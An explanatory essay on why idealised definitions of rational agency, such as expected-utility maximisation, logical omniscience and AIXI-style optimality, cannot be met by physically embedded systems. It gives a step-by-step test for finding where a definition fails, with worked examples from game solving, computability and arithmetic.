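# Definitions of rational agency that no physically embedded system can satisfy

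## What ideal definitions of rational agency require

Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists use "rational agent" to mean something that has goals and beliefs and picks the action that would best serve its goals if its beliefs were right. Researchers have spent about a century trying to define this mathematically, both to prove theorems about agents and to determine which things are agents. A person surely is one, a thermostat probably isn't, and a chess program or a bank is one in some sense. The best-known formal definitions describe an ideal reasoner that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time, so they are hard to use for deciding which things are agents.

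The most familiar definition counts as an agent anything that maximises expected utility under coherent beliefs. Coherent beliefs include certainty about every truth of logic, which no person, crow, chess program or bank has. A thermostat doesn't have it either, so the definition fails to distinguish a person from a thermostat. The mathematics may be faultless, but the definition doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system, meaning anything physical that takes inputs and acts, is an agent.

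### The basic vocabulary

Someone is about to take a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. (The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.) The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker's *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while lugging an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

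- take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. If they were 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the outcomes would rank the same way, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which choice scores higher.

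The 0.6 is a *credence*, a degree of belief in a sentence, from 0 to 1. Credences are *coherent* when they obey the laws of probability, which Bayesian philosophers treat as constraints on rational belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. To be coherent, a walker with credence 0.6 in rain must have credence 0.4 in no rain. If the credence in no rain is 0.5 instead, the walker will think 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.10 and returns £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

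Whether to take an umbrella is a single decision, but most of what agents do comes in long sequences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual set-up. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the record so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. (In the paper it gives probabilities over actions, which makes no difference here.) The *environment* is whatever returns observations in response to the policy's actions. In reinforcement learning it also returns a *reward*, a number at every step, and a good policy collects a lot of reward over time. Utility functions are more flexible. *Utility versus Reward function* assigns rewards to histories and utilities to whole worlds, which can include things the agent never observes.

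The opening definition selects the policy with the highest expected utility over all possible histories. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls this the utility view of agency and gives the classic argument for it, which is that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

### Three ideals

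The opening definition draws on several separate demands. Three of them matter most, and each has a literature of its own.

*Logical omniscience* means believing, with certainty, every logical truth and every consequence of what one believes. This requirement is an unintended result of the standard way of modelling knowledge, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the model with a woman called Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but can't see whether there is also a dog that never barks. Two possible worlds fit her information, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. On Hintikka's account she knows whatever is true in both, so she knows about the hen but not the dog. That is sensible, but a theorem of logic is true in every possible world, so Zoe also knows every theorem,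 however long its proof. Requiring coherent credences has the same effect. Someone asked whether 1,003 is prime may well say "probably", but if they are certain of the rules of arithmetic, their only coherent credence is 0, because 1,003 is 17 × 59.

AIXI, an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, specifies where the credences come from, which the umbrella example took for granted. It starts with every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It discards the environments that conflict with the history so far, works out what each course of action would earn in those that remain, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An AIXI-style definition of agency therefore requires the best action at every step, judged against every computable world, but a best action may not always exist.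 *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and gives a case where an agent always does better by delaying a certain action one more step, but never taking it is worse than taking it at any time. To rule out such cases, the extended model accepts only utility functions that meet a continuity condition.

*Complete preferences* rank every pair of options as better, worse or equally good. Completeness is usually one of the four axioms, and it applies to preference understood as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls a comparative attitude. The requirement seems mild for choices about umbrellas, but less so for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine, where there may be no good answer to whose life contains more good. A utility function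 assigns each life a number, so one life ranks higher or the two are equal, whether or not anyone has a reason for that ranking. The options also include gambles, such as a coin toss that pays a million dollars on heads and brings an hour of painful electric shocks on tails. An agent with complete preferences ranks that gamble against every other one.

### Alexei and Emmy

All three ideals best suit an agent that is outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain the difference between such an agent and an embedded one in *Embedded Agency*.

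Alexei, who is playing a video game, is an example of what Demski and Garrabrant call a "dualistic" agent. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and playing well means finding the inputs with the best outputs. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can only be unsure which game this is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant's main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI.

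Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an *embedded system*: part of the world she acts on, made of the same material, smaller than that world, and limited in time and memory. People, crows and computers are all in her position. Compared with Alexei, she lacks quite a lot:

- She has no fixed channels in and out. Alexei has a screen and a controller, but Emmy's eyes and hands are further pieces of the world. If the world is big enough to hold a copy of her, it isn't even clear which actions count as hers.
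- She has no room for the model. An exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, and, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an agent can't fit inside its own head. Alexei stores every candidate world. Emmy can't store one.
- She has no clean menu of alternatives. Alexei can compare what the game returns for each button. Emmy will take only one action, and which one is a fact about her world like any other. If she already knows she won't take the bus, the probability of her taking it is 0, and the usual formula for how well things would go if she did has her dividing by zero.
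- She has no fixed self. Alexei can treat himself as an atom. Emmy has parts, which can break, change or work against each other, and she can alter them herself, for better or worse.

Some of this is already familiar in philosophy. Christopher Cherniak used the term "finitary predicament" for the fact that anything with a body has coarse senses, limited speed and imperfect memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, nobody disputes that these limits exist. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of rationality should account for them.

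### What no program can do

Size is one obstacle for Emmy. There is another that would remain if she had unlimited memory and all the time in the world.

A problem is *computable* if an ordinary program can solve it, always halting with the right answer. The classic example of an *uncomputable* problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose someone wrote a checker that always got this right. We could then write a program that feeds its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers "stops", the program loops forever, and if it answers "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. A bigger computer wouldn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the computer's size.

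We can still guess whether a program will stop. We start with the guess "runs forever", run the program one step at a time, and change the guess to "stops" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, and from some point on it stays correct. Problems like this are *limit computable*, which means a program can produce successive guesses that settle on the answer, but without indicating when they have settled. If the program is still running after a year, the guess is still "runs forever", and it might be final or might change the next day. Emmy has to act today, so she can use the current guess, but she can't treat it as the answer.

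AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of more powerful stuff than the worlds it acts on.

### Nothing passes, or everything does

A definition of agency meant to separate agents from other systems fails if it is *unsatisfiable*, meaning no embedded system meets it, or *trivial*, meaning every system does. (A definition that measures degrees of agency has a different purpose.) The opening definition looked unsatisfiable, but reading it slightly differently makes it trivial.

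A weaker definition ignores what the system believes and asks only whether its behaviour maximises some utility function. Any policy meets this definition, because there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy yields 1 in every environment, and no policy can yield more, so it maximises expected utility whatever the system's credences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. A thermostat also meets the definition, as does a rock if lying still counts as an action.

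This result depends partly on the all-or-nothing scoring. If the creature earned a point per twitch, lying there twitching might no longer be optimal, because getting up to look for food could let it live longer and twitch more. Leike and colleagues use a similar device constructively. They imagine a reward function that gives reward only while the history belongs to a chosen set of acceptable histories, which shows that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function makes it optimal.

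This means that no record of a system's behaviour can count against the hypothesis that it is coherent, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out. The AI researcher Rohin Shah drew the consequence for goals. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. That seems right. It also means that if someone defends the opening definition by saying that real people behave *as if* they maximise expected utility, the definition then includes the rock as well as people.

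The obvious repair is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows that this works, at least in a very simple setting. Suppose a walker can stay in its current room or move to either of two others at each step, and only the room it ends up in has any value. Staying in room A is optimal only if A is at least as good as B and C, and the same reasoning applies to staying in B or C. A policy of always staying put is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. Always heading for room A, however, is optimal even when A is better than the other rooms, so the restricted definition can distinguish between the two policies.

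The definition sorts walkers into rational and irrational because it includes a choice to count only the final room. A walker who likes staying put has done nothing obviously irrational, and fails only because the theorem assigns no value to that preference. So when a proposed definition uses the phrase "maximises utility", it is worth checking what the utility can depend on.

Even then, the repair solves only the triviality problem. The theorem doesn't need credences because the walker always knows which room it is in and where each door leads. If the walker is uncertain about these things, the opening definition again requires coherent credences, which excludes the person, the crow and the bank.

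## How to test whether any real system could satisfy a definition

The opening definition excluded the person along with the thermostat, and under a slightly different reading it included the rock. Any definition can be checked for both faults in much the same way.

### The procedure

1. Write the definition as a yes-or-no condition on systems. "A rational agent does what is best" won't do. "A system is an agent if, in every environment of some class M, no other policy has a higher expected reward" will, because any given system either has that property or lacks it.
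2. Make every "for all" and every free parameter explicit. The condition in step 1 covers all environments in M and all rival policies. It leaves open which environments M contains, how much a reward next year counts against one today, and whether a policy may toss coins. Order matters too, since one policy that suits every environment is much harder to find than a suitable policy for each.
3. Find the clause that fails. It is usually one of the "for all"s.
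4. Prove the failure on the smallest case, with as few actions and as little memory as possible. Small proofs are easy to check, and they show which assumption caused the trouble.
5. Name the ground, meaning the reason why no embedded system meets the condition.

If step 3 turns up nothing, the definition may be trivial. For example, *Pareto optimality* is a weaker requirement than being best in every environment. It excludes a policy only if some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, over the environments AIXI considers, every policy is Pareto optimal, including AIXI and a policy that always takes the same action. If a rival acts differently from a given policy after some history, there is an environment that gives high reward for the policy's action at that point and low reward for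 the rival's, so the rival can't do at least as well in every environment.

### Four grounds for failure

A definition fails on *uncomputability* if no program can meet it, however long it runs. The standard source is the halting problem, which can turn up in fairly ordinary places. "Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete" (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) finds it in a trading card game, using decks that are legal in tournaments. The cards are arranged so that the game imitates a computer running any chosen program. Creature tokens serve as the memory, with each token's type representing a symbol and its strength representing the distance from the cell that the machine is reading. When a creature dies, other cards trigger the next step. The first player wins if and only if the program halts, so no program can always tell who will win, even though neither player has any decisions left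 to make.

Applying such a result about programs to people and crows also requires assuming that a program with a source of random noise could imitate anything in physics. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call this assumption the strong Church-Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, though most researchers in this area accept it.

A definition fails on *resources* if a program could satisfy it but would need more time or memory than the universe can supply. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that everything in the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang, on 10^90 bits of memory (or 10^120 bits, if gravity can store information too). Suppose a definition requires an agent to store a separate credence for each possible sequence of 500 coin tosses. There are 2^500 sequences, or about 3 × 10^150.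 A program a few lines long could list the credences, but the universe doesn't have enough memory to store them. A short rule could work out each credence on demand, so the definition fails because it requires the agent to store them all.

*Containment* is the problem that arises when a definition requires a system to hold a complete model of a world that includes the system. In the smallest case, a thermostat with one bit of memory sits in a room with one lamp. The bit and the lamp can each be on or off, so this world has four possible states. The thermostat has only two, so it can't have a different internal state for each state of the world. Each extra bit of memory doubles both numbers, so the thermostat always has fewer states than the world.

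Sometimes extra space wouldn't help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, however large the paper. They also point out that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, which could take up little space, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent might satisfy a definition that requires a correct description of the world, but not one that also requires knowing all the consequences.

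The remaining ground is *absence*, which means that a system could meet the definition but none does. No theorem can establish this, so somebody has to examine actual systems, starting with the most likely candidates. The conclusion is only as reliable as that search.

If no existing system satisfies a definition, somebody can still build one that does, and if a definition seems to require too much computation, a better algorithm can make it feasible. But if a definition fails because it requires computing something uncomputable, or because a physical system is contained in its environment, the failure is permanent and the definition has to change.

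### Perfect play, from noughts and crosses to everything

"Plays perfectly" is a good definition to practise on, because whether a real system can satisfy it depends on the game. It can be stated as a yes-or-no condition: a system plays a game perfectly if, in every position, it picks a move that keeps the best result it can still force, whatever its opponent does.

Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, counted 5,478 positions that can occur in noughts and crosses, or 765 if rotations and reflections of a board count only once. A program can score the finished boards as wins, draws or losses and work backwards until every position has a score. Perfect play then means moving to the board with the best score. Any phone can do this, so the definition is satisfiable for this game. Lomont then looked for the smallest table of moves that never loses, and got it down to 96 entries.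 It played 200,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, going first in half of them, and lost none.

The table is so short because it covers only the positions that can come up when a player follows it from the start. If the player always opens in the centre, the table needs no entries for games where they opened in the corner. So "every position" has two readings, and people who solve games have a term for each. Takizawa (2023) explains in *Othello is Solved* that a game is *strongly solved* when we know the result from every position that might arise, and *weakly solved* when we know a strategy that secures the right result from the opening position. Connect Four is strongly solved, according to *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024). Takizawa's program solves Othello only weakly. It never loses from the opening position, but if its opponent blunders, it may draw a game it could have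 won.

Tromp estimates in *John's Chess Playground* that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. The estimate comes from random sampling. In the calculation posted in the 2025 forum thread *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, two million positions were drawn from about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates, and roughly one in eighteen was legal, with a margin of error of about 0.6%.

Perfect chess is computable, because working backwards from the finished games would produce it, just as it does for noughts and crosses. The difficulty is the memory required, though this is a milder problem than it was for the coin tosses. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate of all the memory in the world's computers in 2001 was 10^21 bits. Memory has grown enormously since then, but not by a factor of 10^23, so nobody can store an entry for each of the roughly 10^44 positions. The entries would take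 up only a tiny fraction of the universe's capacity of about 10^90 bits. Strongly solving chess is therefore infeasible for any computer that people have or are likely to build soon, but no law of physics rules it out.

The "game" can now be any computable environment. No agent can act optimally from the first move in all of them. In one environment, the left button gives reward forever and the right button permanently ends it. In another, the buttons are swapped, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first press. Lattimore and Hutter therefore give the agent time to learn. V\* is the value of the best policy from some point on, with later rewards discounted, and V is the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V\* − V shrinks to 0 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly* so if the gap shrinks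 to 0 on average over time, which allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

Even the weak version is out of reach for any program. The proof needs only two buttons and no observations:

- Take any computable policy.
- Build an environment that runs a copy of that policy. It pays 1 whenever the agent presses the button that the policy would not press, and 0 otherwise.
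- The environment is computable because the policy is, so it belongs to the class.
- The best possible policy there earns 1 at every step, and the chosen policy earns 0 forever. The gap stays at 1.

The clause that fails is "in every environment", and the ground is uncomputability.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discounting, no policy achieves the strong version, even an uncomputable one. Suppose one button gives a reward of ½ and the other gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop pressing the bad button many times in a row. But in another environment that looks the same to that policy, a long enough run on the bad button unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press, which the policy never discovers.

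However, the proof assumes deterministic policies. A randomized policy can explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that exploration becomes ever rarer but never stops for good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used randomization to construct an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. It is still uncomputable, as any such agent must be. The definition left unstated whether policies may be random, and allowing them to be changes the conclusion from "nothing can do this" to "no program can do this", which is why step 2 comes before the search for a failure.

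### What the definition is for

*Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (Wentworth, 2019) distinguishes two reasons for wanting a theory of agency. The first is to design artificial agents. A designer needs one design that works well in as many environments as possible, and so wants the strongest properties available, even if most agents lack them. The second is to describe agents that already exist, such as organisms or markets. Someone describing them wants to cover as many as possible, and so accepts weak properties as long as real agents have them. The designer looks for theorems showing that some system with the chosen properties exists, while the describer looks for theorems about what every system with those properties must be like.

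Wentworth's example is *logical induction*, a method of assigning credences to mathematical statements so that the credences eventually become sensible despite finite resources. He considers it a major step forward for designing agents but not much help for describing existing ones, because bacteria and cats probably don't have logical inductors inside them. Humans probably don't either, though he calls that case more debatable. The likely absence of logical inductors from existing agents is not an objection to using them in a design.

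Someone eventually has to build the system, so a designer may use a condition that no system yet meets, but not one that no system can meet. Meeting the condition also isn't enough to make a design good. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and earns 0 from then on whatever it does, is asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better after that step.

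The opening definition was meant to describe real systems, so failing the test rules it out. A definition's purpose is easy to lose track of, because people who describe existing systems and people who design new ones both write about "agents". The post *normative vs descriptive models of agency* calls the two increasingly separate bodies of work, and sums up the design side as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI".

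### How the test goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to confuse "impractical" with "impossible". Othello has roughly 10^28 positions, but Takizawa's search solved the game by visiting about 1.5 × 10^18 of them, or one in every 6.5 billion. This was enough because a proof that one side can secure a draw has to cover every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each. Takizawa listed nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares and picked out 2,587 that would settle the game if his guesses about them were right, which they all were. A count of positions measures only how much computation the most naive method would need, so it can't show on its own that a definition fails.

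Skipping the same share of chess positions would still leave about 7 × 10^34 to search, and nobody knows whether a solver could skip that many. Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next big game to be weakly solved, perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reports a more confident prediction from Musk. Either forecast could be wrong, but it makes sense to predict when a computation will become feasible, whereas no program can ever beat the two-button environment.

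A critic can also wrongly demand that a system exactly satisfy a definition that was meant as a limit. No fraction equals π, but 355/113 is close enough for engineers. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a wiki page from a group that studies the structure of agents, makes a related comparison. Just as there is no greatest fraction below π, there may be no best agent short of an uncomputable ideal, but comparing real agents with the ideal may still be useful. If a definition requires a gap to shrink towards 0, a system can satisfy it without the gap ever reaching 0. To show that a system fails, a critic has to show that the gap doesn't shrink, as the two-button proof does.

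It is also a mistake to overlook a restricted domain where the definition is easy to meet. The two-button environment belongs to the class of all computable environments, but few systems will face an environment built around a copy of themselves. Lattimore and Hutter note that satisfactory standards of optimality exist for *bandits* (rows of slot machines with unknown odds) and for worlds with finitely many states where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Inq becomes computable if the class of environments is finite. Cohen and colleagues ran an approximate version that planned only six steps ahead, in grids where one hidden cell gave a reward three times in four. It did about as well as two established methods on a 10 × 10 grid and beat one of them on a 20 × 20 grid. Anyone who offers a proof of failure should therefore state the class of environments it needs,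 then ask whether anyone defending the definition needs a class that large.

### Questions for any proposed definition

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What must a system do to count? | There is no clear yes or no for a thermostat, a crow or a bank |
| What does each "for all" cover? | "Every position" or "every environment", with no class given |
| Which parameters are still open? | The verdict changes with discounting, coin tosses or memory |
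| What is the smallest case that fails? | A very large number stands in for a proof |
| Is the problem uncomputability, cost, containment or absence? | The critic uses "infeasible" and "impossible" as synonyms |
| Does it require the ideal, or only progress towards it? | The critic objects only that the gap is never exactly zero |
| In which domains is it easy to meet? | The proof relies on environments that no real system will face |
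| Is it for designing one agent or describing existing ones? | A design condition is doing a descriptive job |
| Does a rock pass? | Every policy satisfies the condition |

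## Applying the test to logical omniscience

The opening definition excludes the person, the crow and the bank because it requires logical omniscience. This is already a yes-or-no condition, requiring a system to believe every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. Whether any real system can meet it depends on which logic it covers. For simple yes-or-no sentences the condition is easier to meet than it looks, but for arithmetic no program can meet it.

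### Where the requirement comes from

In Hintikka's model, someone knows whatever is true in every world that fits their information. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write out two rules that follow from this, using Kφ for "the agent knows φ":

- If Kφ and K(φ ⇒ ψ), then Kψ. When φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true in every world the agent considers possible, ψ is true in all of them too.
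- If φ is a logical truth, then Kφ, which is how Zoe came to know every theorem.

Most people can carry out one step of the first rule. But the rule has no limit on the number of steps, so an agent that starts with a few axioms must reach every theorem that follows from them.

The model also can't distinguish between two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France. What he knew is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France or it can't". Hintikka's model therefore implies that William, who died in 1702, also knew this second sentence about nuclear war.

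Requiring coherent credences has the same effect, as with 1,003, because a coherent thinker must find B at least as credible as A whenever A implies B. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any sentence implies a mathematical truth. A coherent thinker must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the only coherent credence is 0. A sensible person's credence of about one in ten is therefore incoherent whether the claim is true or false.

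The Dutch book argument is less convincing here than it was for the umbrella. The walker with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 would lose money to a bookmaker who knew nothing more about the weather, but a bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit someone's credence about π, and losing a bet to someone who has looked up the answer doesn't seem irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected to the argument as implausibly strong, since nobody can be safe from such bets without knowing every logical fact a bookmaker might know. Their own proposal, logical induction, guards only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

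### Three hundred sentences

The simplest logic to test has only true-or-false sentences and the words "and", "or" and "not". If n sentences are independent, they can be true or false in 2^n combinations. For 300 sentences that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than Lloyd's lower figure for the universe's memory, so no system can keep a separate credence for each.

That doesn't show that coherence is impossible, for the same reason that the number of Othello positions didn't show that Othello was unsolvable. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives an example with three people studying an ant colony. One reports that at least 75% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, another that at most a third have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and the last that at most 15% have mandibles. A small table shows that all three could be right:

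| Share of ants | Mandibles | Can carry leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | no |
| 5% | yes | no |
| 70% | no | yes |
| 5% | yes | yes |

In this colony, 80% of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, 30% have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and 10% have mandibles. Finger states the general result that if k credences are coherent, some table with at most k + 1 rows shows it. A coherent list of 300 credences therefore needs at most 301 rows, which a phone could easily store.

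A short explanation can also show that beliefs are incoherent. In another of Finger's examples, a doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, but finds each gene in 60% of patients. The average patient would then have 1.8 of the genes, but the doctor believes that every patient has at least two.

Finding the right rows, or showing that there are none, is harder. Computer scientists call this problem *probabilistic satisfiability*, and it is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can with the ant table. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all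 friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

So anyone who could quickly check any list of credences for coherence could also find the 300 friends and solve tens of thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. This is good evidence that no fast checker exists, but it isn't a proof, because whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions (the P versus NP question) is still open. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result, which is about calculations built from additions and multiplications and doesn't settle P versus NP. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, so a checker could be extremely slow on some lists and still be quick on most of the lists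 people have.

The argument from computational demands also overlooks the difference between checking somebody else's credences for coherence and having coherent credences. Suppose a system stores 301 truth-table rows with weights that add up to 1, and finds its credence in a sentence by adding the weights of the rows where the sentence is true. It answers quickly, its credences are coherent for every compound of the 300 sentences, however long, and it is certain of every tautology. A system with a single row does just as well. A fairly simple program can therefore be logically omniscient in this logic.

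Such a program reasons poorly, though, because it is certain of anything true in all its rows, including many things that aren't truths of logic. If it observes something that none of its rows allows, it has no credences left. Giving equal weight to all 2^300 cases would avoid both problems, but the system would then have to count the cases in which a sentence is true, which is at least as hard as finding one. The resource objection therefore applies to systems that are both coherent and open-minded, and it depends on unproved conjectures.

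### What changes with arithmetic

The language of arithmetic includes numbers, addition, multiplication, and phrases such as "for every number". Its usual axioms, those of Peano arithmetic, are enough to describe what any computer program does. *Logical Induction* (2016) follows the philosopher Haim Gaifman in defining coherence relative to a set of axioms. A sentence has credence 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it. If the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences.

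The axioms leave some questions open. A *complete consistent extension* of arithmetic answers every one of them, yes or no, without contradiction. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) uses the fact that coherent credences amount to a probability distribution over such extensions. That is the key to the impossibility proof, because a program that computed the credences could be turned into a program that writes out an extension:

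1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic, to any precision we ask for, with credence 1 in every theorem.
2. Go through all the sentences in order, keeping a list of the ones accepted so far. The credence that everything on the list is true must stay above 0.
3. For the next sentence φ, consider adding φ to the list and adding "not φ". The credences of the two longer lists add up to the credence of the present one, so at least one is above 0. Compute both more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0, and accept that one.
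4. The list eventually settles every sentence. It never becomes contradictory, because a contradictory list has credence 0. It includes every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0 and can't be accepted.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, rules out any program that does this. The proof is similar to the one for the halting problem. It uses a program D that runs the procedure above until it settles the sentence "D prints 0". If the list accepts the sentence, D prints 1, and if the list rejects it, D prints 0. In both cases D stops, and Peano arithmetic can prove what D printed by following D's steps. The list therefore includes a theorem that contradicts its answer about D, so it is inconsistent.

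The clause "every theorem" fails the test because of uncomputability. Random noise wouldn't help, since Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a program with an unlimited supply of coin tosses still has probability 0 of producing a complete consistent extension. If the strong Church-Turing thesis is true, the result therefore applies to people and crows as well as computers.

How badly the condition fails depends on whether the definition requires credence 1 only in theorems or in every truth of arithmetic. For theorems, coherent credences are limit computable, and *Inductive Coherence* describes a program whose successive guesses approach them. Emmy could run it, though she would never know which of today's credences were final. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that the condition fails much more badly if it covers every truth,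 including those the axioms don't prove. No formula of arithmetic can then define the credences, so no program's successive guesses can approach them.

The proof relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truths. If a formula did define the credences, there would be a sentence S equivalent to "S has credence below 1". If S is true, its credence is 1, which makes it false. If S is false, its credence is 0, which makes it true.

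Mercier and colleagues also consider restricting credences to a part of arithmetic. Credences can be computable and correct about every truth if they cover only sentences that a bounded search can settle, such as "some number below 1,003 and above 1 divides 1,003", because a program can try every candidate. Mercier and colleagues call the restriction draconian, since they want a language in which scientists can state their hypotheses. The restriction does show where omniscience becomes computable, even if it still takes a lot of computation.

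### Factoring a published number

A program can determine by trial division whether a number has a factor in a bounded range. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that a security company published as a challenge over twenty years ago. Its factors follow from the axioms of arithmetic, so a logically omniscient reader would have known them on seeing the number. They became public only on 19 September 2026, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic found them using the company's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors, which anyone can check in a fraction of a second by multiplying them.

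*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the factors of RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). A system that can't find such factors therefore fails the test for lack of resources, and the limit on what can be factored moves. The 2,048-bit numbers that protect much internet traffic are still far beyond that limit. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors the question, estimates that they are about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor by the same method, which would mean about a trillion GPU-years for each one. Nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist.

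However, a single number is a poor test of whether a system can factor. MacFie (2017) argues in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* that it makes no sense to call one isolated question difficult, because some program has the right answer built in. A few lines of code can now store the factors of RSA-896 and output them instantly. Only a family of questions, such as factoring every number of up to 270 digits, can be called difficult.

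Halpern and Pucella mention codebreakers as a reason to want a better model of knowledge. Someone designing a secure system needs to reason about an eavesdropper who can't factor large numbers. In Hintikka's model every eavesdropper already knows the factors, so the model can't represent the security that RSA encryption provides.

### Savage, Hacking and Garber

Leonard Savage, a Bayesian and one of the founders of modern decision theory, raised this problem against his own theory in 1967. He imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet was worth. So following the ideal can be a bad choice for someone whose thinking uses up resources.

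Ian Hacking proposed a repair in the same year. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows, so a false mathematical claim stays possible for someone until they work out that it is false. The person's credence in B has to be at least as high as their credence in A only if they know that A implies B. This seems a fair description of how people are held to account for their beliefs. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out about repairs of this kind, it gives no guidance on what credence to have before the proof arrives. And because the constraint applies only to known implications, a system that never works anything out satisfies it trivially.

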